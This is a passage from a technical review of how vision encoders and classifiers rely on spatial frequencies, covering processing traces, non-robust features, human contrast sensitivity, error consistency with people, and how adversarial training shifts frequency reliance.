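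Architecture mattered too. The best model on every task was an image-text ConvNeXt, and supervised ConvNeXts also scored highly. The self-supervised group had no ConvNeXts, so its low scores may partly reflect the architectures tested.

Predicting the camera is harder to test fairly, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues used Flickr photographs with recorded camera settings and covered the central 95% of each image, which left too little to recognise the subject. They also made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets.

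Every image-text model identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, and some exceeded 30%. No self-supervised model reached 30%. The groups differed less on camera attributes than on image processing, and self-supervised models did best on a few camera settings.

These traces also affect which images have similar encoder outputs. For each photograph, the researchers found the ten others with the most similar outputs and counted how many came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone).

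| Encoder | Training | Neighbours from the same camera type (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Image-text | 70.0 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Image-text | 59.0 |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Self-supervised | 58.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | 57.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised | 54.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | Supervised | 53.1 |

CLIP stands out, while SigLIP is close to MoCo. This test used uncovered photographs, so differences in subject may account for some of the matches.

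To rule out differences in subject, Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs, using a smartphone and an older digital camera to capture the same object or scene from the same angle. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among other photographs. The wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query in one version of the test, and from the same type as the partner in the other.

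Every encoder was worse at matching photos of the same scene taken with different cameras when the wrong answers shared the query's camera type. Image-text models generally had the largest drop. One model found the matching photo almost every time when the wrong answers didn't share the query's camera type, but less than 85% of the time when they did. It sometimes rated a different scene from a similar camera as closer to the query than the same scene from a different camera.

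Photos from smartphones and older cameras can also differ visibly in colour and contrast, and the strongest sharpening can be visible too, so these results don't depend only on imperceptible or high-frequency traces.

How an image was processed can also affect its predicted class. The researchers classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours. For some models, accuracy changed sharply depending on whether the images processed the same way as the test image belonged to the correct class or to the wrong ones. JPEG had the largest effect, and image-text models were again the most sensitive. When the researchers assigned the processing at random, accuracy was only slightly below normal, so the traces do most harm when they are correlated with the classes.

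### Why DINO may keep class detail but lose traces

DINO models keep more class information from the high frequencies than CLIP models do, but they generally keep fewer traces of image processing. This is possible because an encoder can keep some patterns in a frequency band and discard others.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the difference in traces comes from the image alterations used in self-supervised training. Blur weakens the finest compression traces, and converting a view to greyscale removes colour traces. Feather patterns at 32 to 60 cycles often survive a light blur and help identify the photograph, so training a model to match views can still reward it for keeping them. CLIP's training rarely changes the traces, so it does less to make the model ignore them.

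In an appendix, Ramos and colleagues tested this by training CLIP-type ViT-B/32 models on about 15 million Flickr images, with and without DINOv2-style colour changes, greyscale and blur. They trained one pair of models from scratch and fine-tuned another from a model pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. In both pairs, the alterations made a linear classifier much worse at identifying how an image had been processed, and the processing affected class predictions much less. The models in each pair had the same training objective, so the alterations must have caused these reductions. The alterations reduced camera traces less, and less consistently.

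However, alterations can't be the whole explanation. SigLIP encodes fewer JPEG traces than some other image-text models, even though its training doesn't use strong alterations either. Ramos and colleagues note this exception but don't identify its cause.

The appendix also tests only half of the apparent conflict. It shows that alterations can remove traces from a CLIP-type model, but not whether the model then keeps more or less class information in its high frequencies. Blur could remove some of the traces and some of the class information. Running the 32-cycle probe on the retrained models would show how the class information changes. Liu and colleagues' matched CLIP and DINO encoders would also be a good test, because they share an architecture and a training set.

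### Non-robust features

The training objective may also determine which fragile patterns a model learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that adversarial examples exist because standard training rewards the use of non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image.

For two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if, for some *ρ* > 0,

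$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho$$

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change *δ*, so that for some *γ* > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma$$

If an attacker can always lower *y f*(*x*) by 0.5, a feature with an average of 0.8 falls to 0.3 and is robust. A feature with an average of 0.3 falls to −0.2, so it is useful but non-robust. The definition doesn't mention frequency, so a coarse pattern can also be non-robust. Coarse changes can mislead a model, as the low-frequency attacks on vision transformers did.

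To test whether such features help on new images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels look wrong to a person:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image very slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

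They chose the target class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always choosing cat for images of dogs. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
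| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed-rule result is more convincing than the random-target result, despite its lower accuracy. In the fixed-rule training set, a visible dog shape predicts "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would get real dogs wrong. The new network must therefore have learned something useful from the tiny alterations. With random targets, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened.

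Different architectures seem to learn some of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

All of these networks were trained with supervision. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the same features are useful under other objectives. They altered unrelated images until a supervised network responded to them internally as it did to the original training images. The altered images carried the network's non-robust features if it had ordinary training, and robust features if it had adversarial training.

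Li and colleagues then trained encoders on each set with four methods: supervised training, SimCLR, MAE and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They measured each encoder's accuracy with a linear probe and divided it by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular objective, not real features of the images.

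They also ran the reverse test, extracting non-robust features from the self-supervised models. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, where random guessing would give 10%.

| Source of the features | Supervised | SimCLR | MAE | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| MAE | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

SimCLR's features are clearly most useful to SimCLR. The evidence that MAE's features are most useful to MAE is weaker, because they barely helped MAE and helped SimCLR almost as much.

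The results of Ilyas and colleagues are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the two teams define useful features differently. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts labels on new images. Li and colleagues use a much stricter standard, calling a feature truly useful only if every objective can learn a good representation from it.

Faint patterns could easily fail the stricter test and still predict the label. The alterations in the non-robust CIFAR-10 set averaged at most about 2 grey levels per colour value. Learning them would reduce MAE's pixel error very little, and SimCLR's random augmentations may hide them.

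Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between models trained with different objectives, even when both were ResNets. This separation depends partly on how the attack works. Attacking SimCLR's full training loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Pushing the encoder's output away from its output for the original image lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and attacking classification directly lowered it to 0.8%.

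## Do large models use the same frequencies as people?

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) found that people recognise objects from a much narrower range of frequencies than neural networks do. They tested 76 networks, but none was a current large encoder. The best evidence for large models comes from blurring the test images, which makes a CLIP model's choices and mistakes much more like people's.

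### What people can see

The contrast of a striped pattern is how much its bands differ from the average brightness. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast a person can detect. If someone needs a contrast of 0.5% to see coarse stripes and 5% to see fine ones, their sensitivity is 200 for the coarse stripes and 20 for the fine ones. The contrast sensitivity function gives this number at every spatial frequency. In *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe it as the boundary between visible and invisible patterns.

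The curve looks roughly like an upside-down U. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, put its peak at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle. Vision researchers use degrees because a picture takes up a smaller angle when viewed from further away. In an image 3 degrees wide, the peak is at 6 to 12 cycles per image.

Human contrast sensitivity falls at high spatial frequencies mainly because the eye's optics blur fine patterns, and at low spatial frequencies because of lateral inhibition. According to *castleCSF*, a 2024 model of this sensitivity, the inhibition is weak when a coarse pattern changes over time. Sensitivity then stays high at low spatial frequencies, so vision acts as a low-pass filter.

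A brief flash is a change over time. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* estimates the sensitivity to a flash lasting *T* seconds as

$$S_{\text{flash}}(f,T)=\left[\int S(f,w)^2\,T^2\,\mathrm{sinc}^2(\pi wT)\,dw\right]^{1/2}$$

Here *S*(*f*, *w*) is the sensitivity to a pattern of spatial frequency *f* that flickers *w* times per second. The sinc term describes the mixture of flicker rates in a flash of duration *T*, most of which lie below 1/*T*. For a 200-millisecond flash, most rates are below about 5 per second, while a picture shown for ten seconds is almost static.

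People may not use all the fine detail they can see. *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception* describes an experiment in which Schyns and Oliva showed people hybrid images that combined the coarse content of one scene with the fine content of another. After 30 milliseconds, people mostly named the coarse scene, but after 150 milliseconds they mostly named the fine one. *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures* reports that the two researchers later accepted that people can use either scale. Short viewing therefore favours low frequencies, but the benchmark discussed below shows images for 200 milliseconds, which is long enough for people to use fine detail.

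### Masking one band at a time

Subramanian and colleagues tested 14 people and 76 networks with critical band masking. If an observer needs a frequency band to recognise objects, noise in that band should make recognition harder.

1. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20%, which left room to add noise without exceeding the range of pixel values.
2. They added random noise in one of seven octave-wide bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had one of four strengths, each double the last.
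3. The observer chose one of 16 categories. People had unlimited time.
4. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%.
5. They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds, with frequency measured in octaves. A curve with standard deviation *σ* has a width at half height of 2*σ*√(ln 4).

The human curve was 1.0 octave wide, in line with earlier results for letters and stripes. The networks' curves were wider, ranging from 2.30 octaves for a ViT-B to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The highest frequency in the ViT-B's band is about five times the lowest. In the ResNet-50's band it is about 63 times the lowest, which covers nearly the whole range tested.

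Octave-wide noise allows a fairer comparison across frequencies than the single-frequency stripes used for Fourier heatmaps. Natural images have roughly equal energy in every octave, and the noise had equal power in each band, so its strength relative to the photograph was about the same at every frequency.

However, the fitting method may exaggerate the difference in width. It scores each band from 0 to 4, with a higher score if less noise disrupts recognition and a 0 if even the strongest noise doesn't. Suppose a network scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 across the seven bands. A person who tolerates four times as much noise in every band would score 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. The network's curve is four octaves wide at half its peak height and the person's is two, even though they differ only in their overall tolerance of noise.

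Masking also measures sensitivity, and Subramanian and colleagues point out that removing frequencies gives different results from masking them, even in people.

Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias (a correlation of about −0.54), and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. These are correlations between networks that also differ in architecture and training. Adversarial training doesn't fit the pattern, since it widens the band but raises shape bias.

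The networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers, self-supervised models and enlarged ResNets. ViT-B had the narrowest band, but the experiment doesn't show whether a much larger transformer would have an even narrower one.

### Making the same mistakes

A model can be as accurate as a person and still fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this difference. It records only whether each observer was right or wrong on each image:

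$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The observed agreement *c*ₒᵦₛ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement *c*ₑₓₚ is the share that chance would produce, given their accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

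For example, if a model is right on 80% of images and a person on 70%, chance agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If they actually agree on 75% of images, their error consistency is (0.75 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.34.

The 2020 study compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. But consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on images with conflicting shape and texture.

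In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret the error consistency score as a rate of copying. Two equally accurate observers would score 0.3 if one copied the other's response on 30% of images and answered independently on the rest.

The score also has an upper limit when accuracies differ. The model and person in the example can agree on at most 90% of images, so their score can't exceed 0.74. A model that is always right would score 0 against any person who makes mistakes.

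Error consistency is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimate that its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide when measured with 400 images. They re-analysed Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues' benchmark of 17 sets of altered images, in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the models, but many differences between models were too small to be reliable.

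### Imagen's small input

In 2023, a model trained to generate images took the lead on this benchmark. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned text-to-image models into classifiers. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which generate images by removing noise, the method is:

1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. For each class, let the model remove the noise, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
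3. Choose the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original image, averaged over several amounts of noise.

The third generative model, Parti, produces an image piece by piece and can directly calculate how probable an image is given each prompt. The table compares these models with a CLIP ViT-L/14. Accuracy is the average over all 17 sets.

| Model | Input width (pixels) | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
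| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagen | 64 | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 93 | 69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 | 92 | 58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 224 | 80 | 55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 | 57 | 71 | 0.28 |

Jaini and colleagues suggest that the noise in diffusion training, the method behind Imagen and Stable Diffusion, teaches a model to ignore fine texture. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on clean test images, and to 78% on test images with noise added. They conclude that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor, though they acknowledge that their generative models also differ in size, data and input resolution.

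The ResNet-50's errors became only slightly more human-like on clean images, where error consistency rose from 0.21 to 0.24. On noisy images, error consistency fell to 0.18 and accuracy was only 43%. Much of the rise in shape bias came from adding noise at test time, which masks texture whatever the model.

Imagen's input size is another possible explanation. Jaini and colleagues used only its base model, which required shrinking every image to 64 by 64 pixels. An image that size can't contain more than 32 cycles horizontally or vertically, so the shrinking acts as a low-pass filter.

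### Blurring the images for CLIP

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* tested this explanation on OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a CLIP model with a 632-million-parameter image encoder, trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Without retraining the model, the researchers either shrank the test images to 64 pixels and enlarged them again or blurred them with a Gaussian filter.

| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on the benchmark |
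| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred (*σ* = 2.5 pixels) | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

With shrunken images, CLIP surpassed Imagen's error consistency and came close to its shape bias, so generative training isn't necessary for human-like scores. Blurring the images worked slightly better than shrinking them and closed 60% of the gap in error consistency between CLIP and people. With slightly stronger blurring, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80, slightly higher than that of the noise-trained ResNet-50.

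Input size can't explain the high shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti, which receive much larger images. Diffusion noise can't explain Parti's either, because Parti isn't a diffusion model. The prompt may contribute, since CLIP's shape bias was 23 points higher with one prompt than with 80. But of the three generative models, only the one with the small input made more human-like errors than CLIP, as measured by error consistency.

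ViT-22B's shape bias is 27 points higher than OpenCLIP's on original images, but its error consistency with people is no better. Choosing the shape when shape and texture conflict evidently doesn't mean making errors on the same images as people.

For an image 224 pixels wide, a blur of 2.5 pixels halves the strength of patterns at about 17 cycles per image and leaves 8% of the strength at 32 cycles. CLIP still got 72% of the altered images right, the same percentage as people, so this large model can recognise many objects from coarse information.

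However, its answers change when fine detail is present. Blurring the cue-conflict images reduced the share of its shape or texture decisions that followed texture from 40% to 4%. Accuracy on the benchmark was 6 points higher with the detail than without it, so the detail also helps. A model can therefore work without fine detail and still use it whenever it is available.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with how CLIP uses frequencies. Blurring hides texture, so it would raise the shape bias of almost any model that could still recognise the shapes. It also lowered CLIP's accuracy to the human level, which makes high error consistency easier to reach. A useful control would be to lower CLIP's accuracy to 72% in another way, such as by hiding part of each image, and check whether error consistency rises as much.

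The researchers tried high-pass filters, which reduced error consistency. The filters also lowered accuracy drastically, so they don't provide a comparison at the human level of accuracy.

The team also trained a filter to maximise error consistency, and it kept mainly low frequencies. They fitted its 12,544 values on fewer than 12,000 images and tested it on the same images, so its score of 0.38 may overstate how well it would do on new ones. The result still supports the finding that a low-pass filter works best on this benchmark.

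Models' errors could still be more consistent with people's. The highest possible error consistency with the people in the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This is higher than people's average consistency with one another because a model can match the majority on each image, while individual people differ.

### Does the blur imitate the eye?

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* proposes that blurring images makes CLIP behave more like people because it gives the model roughly what reaches a person's visual cortex. The Gaussian that best fits human contrast sensitivity for a 200-millisecond flash has a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest error consistency. Using the human contrast sensitivity curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365.

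If this is right, part of the difference between people and models comes from the eye. A model given a sharp image receives information that a person looking at the same image doesn't, and it may weigh the information they both receive much as a person does.

The contrast sensitivity function describes the faintest patterns people can detect, but most features in a photograph are well above that limit. Cai and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Georgeson and Sullivan in which people adjusted the contrast of one striped pattern until it matched another of a different frequency. For faint patterns, the matches followed the sensitivity curve. For strong patterns, people set nearly the same physical contrast at every frequency, so fine stripes looked about as strong as coarse ones of equal contrast. A filter that weakens all fine detail by a fixed proportion doesn't reproduce this effect, called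 contrast constancy, although the effect may be weaker when an image is flashed briefly.

The masking experiment is also hard to reconcile with the blur result. In their demonstration of the task, Subramanian and colleagues place the typical peak of the human curve at 28 to 56 cycles per image, but the blur that makes CLIP most like people removes nearly everything in that range.

One possible reason is viewing time, which was unlimited in the masking experiment and 200 milliseconds in the benchmark. The masking experiment also used low-contrast images and measured sensitivity to noise rather than reliance. Because of these differences, the blurring result shows that removing fine detail makes CLIP behave more like people, but it doesn't show that CLIP then uses the same frequencies.

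### Contrast in foundation models

Cai and colleagues tested human-like responses to contrast more directly. They gave simple patterns to 45 models, mostly encoders such as DINOv2, OpenCLIP and MAE, and used the angle between two outputs as the difference a model "perceives" between two images. Nine tests covered three abilities:

- **Contrast detection** is noticing a faint pattern on a plain background.
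- **Contrast masking** is the effect of one pattern on the visibility of another. People need more contrast to see stripes on top of similar stripes or noise.
- **Contrast constancy** is judging strong patterns to have the same contrast at different frequencies.

The table shows four of the tests. The first three columns give rank correlations with human data, where 1 is best, and the last gives an error, where 0 is best. "No encoder" means comparing the images directly. ColorVideoVDP is an image-quality measure built to imitate human vision.

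| Model | Detecting stripes | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise | Constancy error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No encoder | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14, with extra tokens | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.260 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.349 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.434 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.260 |

DINOv2 came closest to people on masking, matching them better than even the measure designed to imitate human vision. None of the foundation models reproduced the human detection curve, although DINOv2, like people, was most sensitive to middle frequencies. Cai and colleagues suggest that natural images contain many overlapping patterns from which a model can learn masking, but few barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds.

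DINOv2 had the lowest constancy error of any foundation model, but comparing the images without an encoder did almost as well, and most encoders did worse than this baseline. The direct difference between a striped image and a plain one depends on the contrast of the stripes and hardly at all on their frequency, so constancy doesn't require an encoder.

The masking tests also provide little evidence about fine detail. They measured the visibility of patterns at 2 and 1.2 cycles per degree, which is only about 7 and 4 cycles per image at the image size Cai and colleagues assumed.

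Cai and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more human-like, with no strong correlation between a model's score and its number of parameters. Training data can matter a great deal, however. Of two CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 architecture, the one trained on OpenAI's data scored 0.40 on masking by stripes, and the one trained on LAION's scored 0.88.

Vision-language models show a similar lack of pattern. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) gave eight of these models images of filtered noise and asked each one whether it could see a pattern. They varied the contrast to find the level at which each model answered "yes" half the time, and averaged the results over 25 wordings of the question.

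The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. For some models, the results also depended strongly on how the question was worded, so the test partly measures how a model interprets the question.

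Size had no consistent effect here either. The correlation fell from 0.86 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 0.31 in the 7-billion version, but rose from 0.69 in the smaller InternVL 2.5 model to 0.84 in the larger one.

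## Does high-frequency reliance disappear, or move to other bands?

When a new model depends less on fine detail than an older one, its use of other frequencies may have changed too. The change is removal if dependence on the high band falls and dependence on no other band rises. It is relocation if dependence on another band rises as dependence on the high band falls. In a third case, called addition, the model learns to use more coarse features but continues to use the fine ones.

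This invented example shows how the three outcomes could look. Each number is how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses when a filter removes one frequency band from the test images.

| Model (invented figures) | Low band deleted | Middle band deleted | High band deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Removal | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| Relocation | 42 | 20 | 3 |
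| Addition | 42 | 20 | 15 |

In practice, filtering out high frequencies can miss a model's reliance on fine detail when coarse layout points to the same label. A model that has started using coarse layout as well can therefore look as if it has stopped using fine detail. Testing the model on images that contain only high frequencies helps, because a model that no longer uses fine detail should do badly on them.

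Many studies also report shares instead of amounts, such as the percentage of a gradient's power in each band. Shares always add up to 100%, so when high-frequency reliance disappears, the combined share of the other bands must rise, and the reliance appears to have moved there.

### Training on noise

The best-known evidence that reliance moves to other bands comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption. Noise augmentation adds random pixel noise to the training images. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over five strengths of each corruption.

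| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Lower contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

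Pixel noise has more of its energy at high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and lower contrast mostly change low frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both improved accuracy under noise but reduced it under fog. On ImageNet, noise augmentation raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it under fog from 57% to 47%.

The researchers also put a high-pass filter in front of an ImageNet network. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 65% under fog and from 44% to 49% at lower contrast, but fell from 45% to 40% under Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues write that a high-pass filter lowers accuracy under every corruption, which is true of their CIFAR-10 network but not of this one.

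Fog also has a particular spatial structure, so a more direct test on CIFAR-10 used filtered noise of fixed strength. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the two robust ones. With high-frequency noise, the robust networks did far better.

These tests show that sensitivity moves to other bands, which may not mean that reliance does too. When Krishnamachari and colleagues deleted the high frequencies from test images, a noise-trained network did almost as badly as an ordinary one. Lowering contrast weakens every frequency by the same factor, so the contrast result could instead arise because a network trained to ignore faint noise also ignores faint image content.

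The trade-off isn't inevitable, since AutoAugment raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions. But Yin and colleagues found that the AutoAugment network was more sensitive than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

### Low-frequency weaknesses in transformers

Changing the architecture can also move a model's weakness to a different frequency band. Standard adversarial attacks change pixel values directly and tend to add fine patterns, which may make convolutional networks look less robust than transformers. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee therefore added an attack on phase, which shifts the stripes of each frequency without changing their strength.

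The pixel attack was the most effective attack on ResNets, and the phase attack was the most effective on ViTs and Swin-B. The phase attack mainly changed high frequencies when targeting ResNet-50 and low frequencies when targeting the transformers. Restricting it to the highest frequencies made it least effective against ViT-B.

Against ResNet-50, the attack was stronger with the same restriction than without it. An unrestricted attack could have made the same changes, so the search evidently didn't always find the strongest attack. Small differences between models may therefore not mean much.

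The transformers were more vulnerable than the ResNets to phase attacks, but about equally robust once the typical change fell below roughly one grey level. The transformers in the main comparison were also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while the ResNets were trained only on ImageNet, although the paper reports similar trends for models trained on the same images.

In a separate test without an attack, Kim and colleagues combined the phase of one photograph with the amplitudes of another. In 34% of cases, ViT-B chose the class of the photograph that supplied the phase, compared with 2% for ResNet-50. This is good evidence that ViT-B depends more on phase, but weak evidence about which band matters, because every frequency has a phase.

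The attacks suggest that vulnerability, at least, moves to other frequency bands from one architecture to another. This agrees with the filtered attacks described earlier, in which a plain ViT-L/16 resisted high-frequency changes well but lost more accuracy to low-frequency ones than a modern convolutional network did.

### What does adversarial training do to the bands?

Three studies of adversarial training seem to disagree about what it does.

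*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro et al., 2023) tests networks on hybrid images, which combine one photograph's frequencies below a cut-off with another's frequencies above it. When the cut-off is low, most of the hybrid comes from the second photograph, so a network usually predicts that photograph's class. As the cut-off rises, the prediction switches to the first photograph's class. The reversal frequency is the cut-off at which both predictions are equally likely. A low reversal frequency means the network needs only a few low frequencies to predict the first photograph's class.

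For an ordinary network trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the reversal frequency was about 8.4 cycles per image. It was 5.9 for a network trained to represent images somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does, and this training also made the network more robust. Li and colleagues then tested networks that others had trained to resist attacks or corruptions. Compared with ordinary networks, all of them had lower reversal frequencies, and the smallest changes that could fool them contained more low-frequency power.

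*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* examines individual units instead of whole networks. It reports that units in robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer to those preferred by neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that robust networks have fewer units tuned to high frequencies.

A lower reversal frequency is consistent with high-frequency reliance either disappearing or moving to other bands. A network that lost some fine features without gaining coarse ones would also switch to the low-frequency photograph sooner.

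Using noise masking, Subramanian and colleagues compared ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, and found that stronger training widened the band in which noise disrupted recognition. They consider this compatible with Li and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because the bands remained centred on low frequencies as they widened.

The third study, *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* by Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, tested networks on filtered images and concluded that some robust models do better on high-frequency images and worse on low-frequency ones. The comparison is between two kinds of adversarial training, not between adversarial and ordinary training. One kind limits how much the attack can change any single pixel, and the other limits the total change to the image. The table gives accuracy in percent when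 choosing among 16 categories. XCiT-S12 is a transformer about the size of a ResNet-50.

| Model and training | Colour photographs | Low-pass images | High-pass images | Reduced contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 97.2 | 39.0 | 33.7 | 83.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (total limit) | 92.8 | 40.3 | 26.2 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (pixel limit) | 91.3 | 38.5 | 30.7 | 29.3 |
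| XCiT-S12, ordinary | 98.9 | 46.7 | 69.8 | 98.9 |
| XCiT-S12, adversarial (pixel limit) | 96.9 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 47.6 |

Both kinds of adversarial training lowered accuracy on high-pass images, which agrees with Li and colleagues. The drop was especially large for the transformer. Accuracy on low-pass images hardly changed for the ResNet and fell for the transformer, so neither model got better at recognising objects from coarse information alone. On this test, adversarial training seems to remove high-frequency reliance rather than move it to other bands.

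The last column may help explain the widening that Subramanian and colleagues found. They reduced their images to 20% contrast before adding noise, and adversarially trained networks do very badly at low contrast. A network that can barely recognise such images will fail when a little noise is added in almost any band. This makes its band look wide, because the fitting method gives wider curves to networks that tolerate less noise overall. Consistent with this, the more robust networks in the masking study were also more sensitive to noise at their most sensitive frequency. High-pass images are usually faint, so low contrast may also explain some of the losses on them.

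Even without this problem, deleting a band and adding noise to it can give different results, because noise can do harm in a band the network doesn't need. Suppose a network adds up its evidence for the correct class and answers correctly if the total is above 0. It gets 3 points from coarse layout and 1 from fine detail. Deleting the detail leaves 3 points, so the answer stays correct. Strong noise in the same band could turn the 1 into −4, which makes the total −1 and the answer wrong.

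The opposite can happen in a network that needs more than 3.5 points. Deleting the detail leaves only 3, so the network fails. But if the network averages the detail over many places in the image, noise might lower the detail's contribution only from 1 to 0.8, and the total of 3.8 is still enough.

An adversarially trained network can therefore rely more on coarse than fine information in hybrid images and still make errors when noise covers a wide range of frequencies. The hybrid and filtering results both show that the network uses the high band less. It is less certain whether it also comes to depend more on the low band, because the hybrid test can't distinguish that from reduced reliance on the high band, and the low-pass test shows no clear gain.

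### Changing the bands without the robustness

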